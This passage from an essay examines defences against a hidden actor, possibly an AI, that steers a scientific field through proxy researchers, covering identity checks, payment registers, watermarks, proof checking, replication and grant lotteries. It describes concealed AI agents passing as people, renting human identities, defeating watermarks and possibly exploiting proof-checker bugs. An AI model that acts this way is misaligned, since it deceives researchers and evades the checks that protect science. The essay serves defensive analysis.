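In March 2025 STM proposed a framework for verifying researchers, which STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* presents as a draft for consultation. A publisher first decides how much harm a false identity could do. It then offers several ways to pass the check:

- confirming a university email address or signing in through the university's own login page
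- connecting an ORCID record that has trust markers
- showing a passport or driving licence
- speaking to the journal by phone or video

A passport shows who someone is but not that they do research. A long list of publications shows that somebody does research, but an impostor can claim another person's list. A university login is some evidence both of who someone is and that they do research.

A dishonest administrator can still create an account for an invented person at a real university, and a real researcher can lend an account to someone else. The impostors who reviewed for AI conferences mostly had working email addresses at reputable universities. Hylke Koers of STM concedes that no framework can eliminate all fraud, according to The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025).

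Sending a confirmation link to each author's university address at submission would have prevented some of the known cases. Someone used the name of Mohamed Shaaban, an electrical engineer in Taiwan, to publish a paper in *Results in Engineering*. Retraction Watch reports that the journal first wrote to his university address after the paper was out. A link sent there at submission would have alerted him months earlier.

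Spinellis, whose name appeared on a paper he had not written, wants ORCID to verify each person's identity and to let only someone logged in to an author's ORCID account attach a new paper's DOI to that author. He also wants universities to publish digitally signed statements of who works for them. Under these rules, the journal that used his name could not have registered the article as his.

Journals have been slow to adopt any of this. Lloyd wrote in *Moving From Identifier to Identity for Researchers* (April 2026) that most editorial platforms still accepted a personal email address as proof of identity. Lloyd belongs to STM's working group and runs a company that sells identity software. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (June 2026) listed identity verification among the tools still "in development". No one has shown how much it would help, and a software supplier's slide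 in ChronosHub's *Trust Through Verification* (2025) describes the impact on research integrity as "still a hypothesis".

Lloyd argues that even small extra costs could make fraud unprofitable for businesses that create identities in bulk. That is plausible for a paper mill that sells a first authorship for under $800, but a hidden actor that needs only 20 names can afford to recruit 20 real people, who would pass every check honestly.

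### Proving that someone is a person

A personhood credential digitally proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. An issuer, such as a government, must give each person at most one credential. The holder must also appear under a different pseudonym at each website, and nobody can be able to link the pseudonyms, even if the websites and the issuer work together. The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break strong cryptography.

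This is close to the irreplaceable pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick recommended. A journal could know that three anonymous reviewers were three different people, and could permanently ban one of them. In the earlier example of a speciality with 1,000 reviewers, limiting each person to one account would remove the 80 invented reviewers and cut the chance that proxies form a majority of a paper's reviewers from 2.4% to 0.11%.

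Every EU member state must provide its residents with a digital identity wallet. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, describes how websites could use these wallets to admit only visitors whom a person vouches for. The person shows an identity document in the wallet to an issuer, which returns a fixed number of anonymous tokens for a set period. The person spends one token to start a session on a website. If the website accepts several issuers, then

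identities per person ≤ tokens from issuer 1 + tokens from issuer 2 + …

Someone who gets one token from each of three issuers can appear as three people. Even the limit of one token per issuer is not yet secure, because current wallet rules let a user create several pseudonyms with the same issuer and collect more tokens.

People can also rent out their identities. Porcelli cites Idena, a network that verified its members were human by having them all take a test at the same time. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of its accounts, often by paying members for their keys. AI agents can now look for willing people on their own. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found 303 open job offers on RentAHuman on one day in February 2026, when the site advertised 539,000 registered workers. Porcelli reports that jobs on such a marketplace have included credential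 fraud and getting around login checks, at a median price of $25. If renting an identity once also costs about $25, replacing the 80 invented reviewers with rented identities would cost about $2,000.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the holder of a verified account might hand it to an AI, but argue that one account can do much less harm than hundreds. That is true of someone spreading disinformation on social media, but less so of a journal editor, who can accept dozens of papers through a single account.

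### Who did the work

Many journals print a statement of what each author contributed. In theirs, Richardson and colleagues report that four of the five authors designed the research, three performed it and all five wrote the paper. Authors supply these statements themselves, so an academic who signs a company's draft can falsely claim to have written it.

Requiring specific disclosures helps even when people lie, because a specific false claim is easier to act on than a vague true one. People still disagree about whether the acknowledgements in the glyphosate review disclosed enough. If the journal had required the authors to state who wrote the first draft, they would have had to name Monsanto's employees or tell a lie that the company's emails could later disprove.

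### Who paid

Authors also fill in their own conflict-of-interest forms, but in American medicine researchers can check the answers. A US law requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) publishes the reports in a register called Open Payments, and doctors can review the entries about themselves. In 2026 companies must report any payment of at least $13.82, and smaller payments if they total more than $138.13 over the year, according to CMS's *Data Collection*. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* reports that the 2025 data contain 17.07 million records worth $14.67 billion, including $9.5 billion for research.

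Two studies compared the register with what speakers at surgical conferences disclosed. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* covers 683 authors of talks in 2023 and 2024. Of the 165 who had received payments the study counted as significant, 82 had disclosed nothing. *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* reports that 37 of 73 such authors at another meeting had not disclosed. Those 37 had received an average of $93,056 each.

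The first study also reports that 88% of authors made proper disclosures, but most of them had no significant payments to declare. Both studies had to exclude more than half the authors, and authors may take more care with a journal's form than with a conference slide. Still, about half the people with something important to declare did not declare it, and as far as anyone knows, they were not even trying to conceal a scheme.

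With Open Payments, anyone could have seen which cardiologists the heart drugs' manufacturers were paying and, a year later, that the payments to Winkle had stopped. The National Institutes of Health could also have ignored company-funded trials when awarding grants, as under the selective policy in Holman and Bruner's model.

The register would have revealed less about the other sponsors. Wyeth apparently did not pay the academics who signed its articles, so their names would have appeared only if Wyeth had reported the free ghostwriting as a benefit to them. The register would not have covered Monsanto's payments for work on a weedkiller.

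Other countries record less. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* names France and Portugal as the main ones with legal requirements. Elsewhere, drug industry associations usually run the registers, and many let doctors opt out. In the United Kingdom, companies report only an estimated 55% of payments under the recipient's name. The article also warns against expecting too much from publicity, because doctors hardly switched from brand-name drugs to cheaper generics after some US states set up earlier registers.

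A register that records only the last payer would not reveal an actor who pays through a front organisation. Such a register for psychology in 1958 would have listed the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology and not the CIA. To find the CIA, an investigator would have needed to know who funded the Society. The register would also have listed the Society's cover grants, made to look respectable, alongside the others. If a foundation funds 20 proxies and 180 unrelated people as cover, an investigator who correctly suspects the foundation still has only a 10% chance of picking a proxy at random from its list of grants.

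Many journals charge a fee for each paper, and publishers could make more use of the payment records. Shaaban wants the publisher, Elsevier, to find out who paid for the paper published under his name. An impostor who used a personal bank card may be easy to trace this way, but one who paid through a chain of companies would not be.

### Reviews, study plans and data

Journals vouch for the reviews they publish. For papers submitted since June 2025, *Nature* publishes the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies, but names the reviewers only if they agree. Many other journals publish neither. Oviedo García's study of reviewers who asked for citations depended on published reports, and the test of *PLOS ONE*'s editors depended on the journal publishing the editors' names.

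If the reviews had been published, readers of Wyeth's article would have seen the reviewer's objection about breast cancer. DesignWrite's reply would still have seemed to come from the academic, because correspondence with a journal doesn't show who drafted it.

Preregistration mainly guards against bias, but it also creates a record. Researchers file their plan with a registry before they begin, and the registry confirms the filing date. Medical journals that follow ICMJE's rules have required this for clinical trials since 2005, but it is much less common in fields where studies are quick and cheap. A registry would list all 40 of the proxies' comparisons of methods A and B, including the 20 they never published. But if a comparison takes an afternoon on a computer, a proxy can run it first and register it only if A wins.

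A server can prove that a data file existed by a certain date without storing the file. The researcher's computer calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the server signs the hash together with the time. Anyone who receives the file later can recalculate the hash and compare it with the signed one. A match does not show that the file's contents are true. Even an ordinary registration time can be useful, as it was for the backdated papers on Zenodo.

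An instrument could go further by signing its own output. A microscope would use a secret key to sign each image with the time and the microscope's serial number, and a journal would check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. If a paper mill used one image in ten papers, the signatures would show the same microscope and the same second in all ten. If the data in the Greek obesity paper were invented, as Spiegelman believed, its authors would have had no signed files to send. Journals do not generally ask for signed laboratory data, and old microscopes cannot produce it.

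A signature verifies the image but not the label on the dish. Someone can photograph healthy cells, call them treated cancer cells and have a validly signed file. Much research also uses no instrument that could sign its data. The dog-park hoaxers could have typed their fabricated data into a spreadsheet and had a server timestamp it.

### Records of AI use

Most publishers let authors use AI systems but not list them as authors. The Association for Computing Machinery, for example, requires authors to acknowledge generative AI tools, as Monperrus and colleagues note. Only the author vouches for the disclosure, and the reporter who tested *IEEE Access* deleted it.

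A watermark can reveal that a model wrote a text even if the author conceals it. In a common design, a secret key splits the model's vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model chooses more often from one of them. The developer can later use the key to count the words from the favoured half. In 200 words of unwatermarked text, there would be about 100, give or take 7. Fewer than one in ten million such passages would contain 140 or more by chance.

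Rewriting the text weakens a watermark, and Spinellis notes that people can adjust openly available models and run them on a laptop. A rule requiring developers to make their models' text detectable would be hard to enforce for such models. Watermarks might have exposed the articles in the journal that misused his name, if the publisher had used a model that adds them. But honest authors also use AI, so a watermark in a sound paper on method A would show only that its author used AI to help write it.

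An AI developer's logs can show what someone asked a model to do. If Wyeth had planned its hormone articles with a commercial chatbot, the developer might have logs of requests to play down the risk of breast cancer, much like the planning documents that emerged in court. But an actor that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no such logs with a developer.

Journals could ask authors to submit the logs behind a paper. The developer could confirm that a log was genuine, but authors could leave out conversations from another account. Logs also contain unpublished ideas, which researchers may not want to show to an editor who works on the same subject.

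Identifiers for AI agents would show whom an agent works for. Porcelli describes Web Bot Auth, a system that automated programs use to sign their requests to websites. Porcelli also describes an extension of common login standards that lets a person authorise an agent and restrict what it does. Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead carry proof that it acts for a real person, without naming the person. If the person lets it cause harm, a website could stop accepting their agents. With an identifier, the matplotlib maintainer could have learned who owned the agent that attacked him.

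These identifiers work for agents that admit to being agents. Adler and colleagues expect trustworthy agents to identify themselves voluntarily, which would make the others look suspicious. But a concealed AI would claim to be a person, and in Porcelli's scheme, a program that uses its owner's tokens looks exactly like the owner.

### Applying the records to the 20 proxies

The table shows what each record could reveal about the four kinds of proxy in the field of 10,000 researchers.

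| Record | Who vouches for it | Fabricated papers | Invented people | Ghostwritten papers | Honest researchers chosen by the actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | University or document checker | Nothing | That the person does not exist | Nothing | Nothing |
| Personhood credentials | Issuer | Nothing | Several accounts with one owner | Nothing | Nothing |
| Contributor statements | Authors | Nothing | Nothing | The writer, if the authors are honest | Nothing |
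| Payment registers | Payer | Payments to the authors | Nothing | Payments to the signers | The last payer |
| Published reviews and named editors | Journal | Editors who accept many bad papers | Reviews with similar wording | Objections that the authors dismissed | Nothing |
| Preregistration | Registry | Changes of plan | Nothing | Results left out of a report | Studies left out by mistake or choice |
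| Timestamps and signed data | Server or instrument | Data that no instrument recorded | Backdated papers | Nothing | Nothing |
| Watermarks | AI developer | AI-written text | AI-written text | AI-written text | Nothing |
| AI logs | Whoever runs the model | Requests to invent data | Requests to invent a person | Instructions and drafts | The actor's plan for choosing them |
| Agent identifiers | Agent's registered owner | Nothing | Agents that admit to being agents | Nothing | Nothing |

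Identity checks work against invented people because the false name is the whole deception. A real professor who signs a company's draft gives a true name, employer and publication list. The professor hides dealings with the company, so only a record of those dealings (money, instructions or the use of tools) can reveal the deception.

Honest researchers whom the actor chooses to fund cannot disclose a sponsor they have never heard of, so their disclosure forms would not reveal the actor. The useful records are the ones the actor creates when it moves money into a foundation or asks an AI whom the foundation should support, but the actor has the most control over these.

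Identity checks make the other records easier to use. An investigator who wants to match a payment to a paper has to know that the Wei Zhang in the register is the Wei Zhang on the paper. A university can also question a verified author, and a court can order that author to hand over emails. STM therefore prefers a proven identity with no research history to an impressive history that nobody can tie to a person.

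### Costs and objections

Strict checks could shut out honest people. Some universities lack the technology for shared logins, researchers who often change jobs may prefer a personal email address, and some researchers have no institution. SCImago Lab found that institutions in the top-ranked quarter had confirmed 1.71% of their ORCID affiliations, compared with 0.24% in the bottom quarter, so a journal that rewarded trust markers would mostly reward people at prestigious institutions. Lloyd warns against "replacing an integrity problem with an exclusion problem" and wants equivalent routes for people without an affiliation. A passport check is one such route, but STM itself asks whether it would be too intrusive. Porcelli's scheme would exclude anyone without an EU identity document in a digital wallet.

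Other critics worry about anonymity. A junior scientist may not want to sign a harsh review of a powerful colleague's paper, and many of the people who expose fraud on PubPeer use pseudonyms. Personhood credentials could protect them, since a website would learn only that each of them is a person. But Porcelli acknowledges that a government that runs the issuer would know who holds tokens, though not where they spend them. The government could also stop someone from getting more tokens by cancelling their identity document. A whistleblower who suspects that a state is steering a field would have reason to avoid that state's credentials.

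Checks also take time, and STM expects that if a journal introduced them alone, some authors would move to journals with fewer demands. ChronosHub advises publishers to start with optional checks and to use progress bars and badges to encourage authors to complete them. Optional checks would avoid driving authors away, but an impostor could decline them.

A verified name may also make readers too trusting. Lloyd suggests that publishers could reward verified researchers with a visible mark on their publication history, like the tick on LinkedIn profiles. The glyphosate review listed three real scientists with long careers as its authors, and each could have earned the mark.

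## Checks that work without knowing who is behind the research

An expert who had read the studies behind the glyphosate review could judge its conclusions without knowing who wrote it. A field can protect itself similarly, using some checks that test a claim whatever its source and others that limit how much anyone can influence which questions the field studies.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematical proofs are the easiest claims to separate from their authors. Nobody had to trust Levent Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic to accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The statement that certified it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports four checks:

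1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file of raw proof steps.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared what Alpöge's code proves with the version in Mathlib.
4. The steps are valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

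The fourth check needs several programs because a bug in one could let a false proof through. De Moura, who created Lean and in August published two accounts of bugs in its checker, says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the proof. Breitner says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen one try this unless someone asked it to.

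Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, along with a proof that con-leche never accepts a false theorem (assuming set theory is consistent). So Claude wrote one of the programs that checked Claude's proof. Anyone uncomfortable with this can use another checker. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda, which is independent of con-leche, accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes.

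The first check still depends on people to confirm that the Lean statement matches the paper's claim. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Nobody could prove that version, but a statement that is accidentally too weak would be easier to prove than the real theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

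A proof checker also doesn't assess which problems people chose. Braverman (2026) explains in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that mathematicians could once mostly assume a theorem mattered if it solved a notoriously hard problem or advanced an established goal. Now that machines can produce proofs in bulk, he argues, mathematicians have to decide openly which questions are worth discussing. In a declaration that Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 Fields Medal winners call solving problems only a "tool and proxy" for understanding and warn that mass-produced results could damage the subject.

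A hidden actor with a capable AI could therefore fill one corner of mathematics with correct theorems that would pass every check. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends that humans shape the direction of the subject. That would help against an AI acting openly, but less against one whose proxies are among those humans.

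### Repeating calculations and experiments

Other sciences have no equivalent of Lean, but other researchers can repeat the work. The simplest way is to rerun a paper's calculations on its own data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried this with 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of articles from the final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data, because they often could not reconstruct how the original researchers had cleaned the data and decided what to exclude.

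AI allows such checks on a much larger scale. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model on the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. Some discrepancies may be trivial, so this does not mean that most of the conclusions are wrong. If a whole field relied on one model for these checks, whoever controlled that model could influence which papers came under suspicion. Using a second model from another developer would reduce that risk.

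Repeating an experiment can often expose invented data, which rerunning the calculations cannot do. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers, usually with samples large enough to almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. The new results were statistically significant in the same direction as the original for 55.1% of the claims. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

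Suppose the 20 proxies in the field of 10,000 researchers each publish one fabricated result about an effect that does not exist. At the usual significance threshold, each result has about a 2.5% chance of replicating by luck, so on average 0.5 of the 20 would replicate. The field could discard the rest without learning that the papers were connected. But a failed replication would not identify a fabricator, since nearly half the claims in the large study also failed.

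A single replication may not even settle whether a claim is true. The replicators applied 13 definitions of success, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the definition. López-Nicolás (2026) reanalysed the data in *Evaluation of replication success* and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. To protect itself from false results, a field therefore has to fund several replications of the claims it relies on most.

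Replication does little against selective publication, as in the earlier example where the proxies reported only method A's wins. To correct that bias, another laboratory would have to test A and B on problems the proxies did not choose.

### Accepting papers before the results exist

Registered reports make it harder to hide unwelcome results. A journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

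*An Excess of Positive Results* looked at the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of this gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they doubt. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in sport science. Of all the hypotheses tested, 54% were supported in registered reports and 79% in ordinary papers, but the researchers could find only ten registered reports to include.

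Filing a plan without the journal's promise to publish may do much less. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not, and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. Researchers also often depart from their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis of brain-recording studies in which only 15 of 92 published papers fully followed the registered plan. The analysis included some registered reports, so reviewers need to compare the finished paper with the plan in either format.

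If journals accepted comparisons of A and B only as registered reports, the proxies would find it harder to leave out B's wins. They could still run quick comparisons in secret first, as they could with preregistration. An editor could make that useless by accepting the plan and then drawing the test problems at random from a long list. A proxy could not know in advance which method would win, and if the methods are equally good, A would win only about half the time. A proxy could still withdraw a paper after a bad result, but the journal would have a record of the withdrawal.

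### Tests that rivals accept

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. A supporter of method B has good reason to object if all the test problems favour method A, even without suspecting a hidden actor. The protection depends on the supporter being sincere, because an actor could place a proxy on each side and have B's representative accept a bad test. The study would also provide no evidence about a third method that neither side supports.

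Independent teams can instead analyse the same evidence without talking to one another. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, give the example of the Event Horizon Telescope, where four teams used different methods to image a black hole and compared their images only at the end. A proxy on one team could have distorted that team's image, but not the other three.

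A large independent trial can correct a whole literature, as the CAST trial did for heart drugs. Suppose a neutral team draws 100 problems at random from those the field cares about and compares methods A and B on each. If they are equally good, A should win about 50, give or take 5. Someone who had read only the proxies' 20 papers might have expected A to win at least 90. If A's true win rate were that high, a result near 50 would be practically impossible.

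The list of problems then needs protecting. If proxies have spent five years persuading the field that the problems that suit A are the important ones, even a properly run random draw will favour A. The organisers could compile the list from older papers or from what people outside the field need, but they would have to defend that choice to researchers who think the field has moved on.

### Keeping rival methods alive

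Philosophers of science have studied how a field can avoid settling on one approach too early. Wu and O'Connor review computer models in which scientists test whichever option they currently think best. An unlucky run of results can lead everyone to abandon the better option, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. In 1954, for example, a flawed study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they blamed ulcers on acid. The work that overturned this view appeared in 1983.

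The remedy is transient diversity, in which a field keeps several approaches going long enough to test them properly. This would help against a hidden actor because the actor benefits when researchers stop testing B. If a funder reserved money for 1,000 trials of B a year, and B succeeded 55% of the time and A 50%, one year's trials would probably reveal the difference. The expected 550 successes are about three standard deviations above the 500 expected from A.

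Wu and O'Connor would prefer funders to give most of their money to the leading approach and a smaller amount to its rivals. They suggest long-term grants for laboratories that keep working on unpopular ideas, since many laboratories cannot easily change subject. Researchers in these laboratories would take more risk with their careers, so funders might owe them extra compensation.

Funding rival approaches faces practical obstacles. Some fields have dozens of funders that do not coordinate, and American businesses pay for 72% of the country's research and development. In medicine, it may be unethical to keep giving patients a treatment that almost every expert thinks is worse. Experts also disagree about which rivals deserve support, and a hidden actor's proxies on a funding panel could argue for the weakest ones.

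Some ways to preserve diversity do more harm than good. In the models, a field is more likely to find the truth if its members communicate less, but Wu and O'Connor reject limiting communication as a policy because it slows learning and can leave the field permanently divided. Stubborn scientists also keep rival ideas alive, but too much stubbornness has the same drawbacks. Wu and O'Connor would rather promote work by researchers whom their colleagues tend to ignore, and require companies to share their private findings, perhaps after a delay. A sharing rule could force a known company to reveal withheld results, but it would be much harder to enforce against a hidden actor, because nobody would know that it had any results to share.

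Diversity can also help a hidden actor, as it helped the company in Holman and Bruner's model. Wu and O'Connor accept that quick agreement may be better when outside interests are exploiting a disagreement. A field could reasonably protect funding for a rival method until a large independent trial has tested it, and then end that protection.

### Giving out grants by lottery

A grant lottery makes it harder for an actor to use its own grants to attract public funding. Under the usual proposals, reviewers first reject weak applications and may accept a few outstanding ones. The funder then draws the remaining winners at random.

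Suppose a speciality has 100 researchers, and a hidden actor has funded 20 of them so generously that they publish more than anyone else. If a public agency has 20 grants and awards them by number of publications, all 20 go to the actor's favourites. A lottery among the 80 best applicants, including all the favourites, would give them five grants on average.

The evidence that random funding would protect a real field comes from simulations, such as the one described earlier in which a random funder weakened a company's influence. Although that funder could afford to support every scientist, in some runs the scientists never fully agreed on the right conclusion. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto call for more modelling before anyone commits to the policy.

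The first round of a lottery can also let bias back in. Wu and O'Connor cite an argument that funding gaps between Black and white researchers would persist if reviewers still decided who qualified. A reviewer who judges applicants by their number of papers would likewise favour the hidden actor's researchers. The actor can also get more tickets by having its researchers submit more applications. If each of the 20 favourites entered three good applications and everyone else entered one, the favourites would hold 60 of the 120 tickets and win ten grants on average. The agency would need to limit each person to one application and check that the applicants are different people.

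### Watching for concentration

A field could also monitor how much of its work depends on a few methods or funders. Economists measure concentration in a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *sₙ*²

If ten foundations each provide a tenth of a field's money, *H* = 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one actor secretly controls four of them, the true figure is 0.4² + 6 × 0.1² = 0.22. Someone working from the public list would still calculate 0.10, so a low *H* for funders is weak evidence that funding is dispersed unless the monitor knows where the foundations get their money.

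An actor cannot disguise concentration of methods in the same way, because papers must state their methods. If method A's share of the field's papers rises from 50% to 80% and method B has the rest, *H* rises from 0.50 to 0.68. The rise might only mean that A works better, so the field's response should do no harm if everybody is innocent. A scientific society could agree in advance to pay for an independent comparison with the main rival whenever one method passes 75% of papers. If A wins fairly, the society has spent some money on a useful result.

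A patient actor could avoid detection by staying below the threshold. The threshold would also miss questions that nobody studies, because they never appear in a count of papers. To find those, the society could ask doctors, engineers or other users of the research what they need to know and compare their answers with what the field publishes.

### Planting an influence to see who notices

Investigators could estimate how often a field detects steering by planting an influence themselves, with permission, and waiting. If they planted 20 separate influences and nobody noticed any, the detection rate for influences of that kind would probably be below 14%. (At 14%, people would miss all 20 only about 5% of the time.)

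The safest version of the test would use an artificial literature, so nobody's career would depend on the result. The organisers could create 2,000 papers about two imaginary methods, have one concealed actor control 20 of the authors, and ask volunteers to find them. The organisers would know which authors were controlled, so they could count false accusations as well as correct ones. But the volunteers would know there might be something to find, as the teams auditing Anthropic's model did. The organisers could make the test fairer by including collections with no hidden actor.

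A test in a real field would be more realistic but harder to justify. A national academy might set up a foundation with a neutral name and use it to fund 20 honest researchers who already favour A. The recipients could not fully consent without learning about the test. Like Jay Schulman, they might later find colleagues suspicious of work they had done in good faith. Supporters of B would face better-funded competition, and if the plan worked, the academy would have biased the field it was trying to protect. A volunteer investigator might also accuse an innocent person.

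The academy could reduce some of these harms by asking a scientific society's members to agree in advance that a test might happen within the next five years. That would be more consent than Bohannon or the dog-park hoaxers got from the editors they deceived. The academy would also need to deposit a sealed, timestamped plan with an outside body, because otherwise a real hidden actor, once exposed, could claim it had only been running a test.

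An ethics committee might approve a few small grants lasting a year, with full disclosure afterwards. But a scheme that small might escape notice because it changed so little, and the result would be weak evidence about an actor that spends ten years and millions of dollars.
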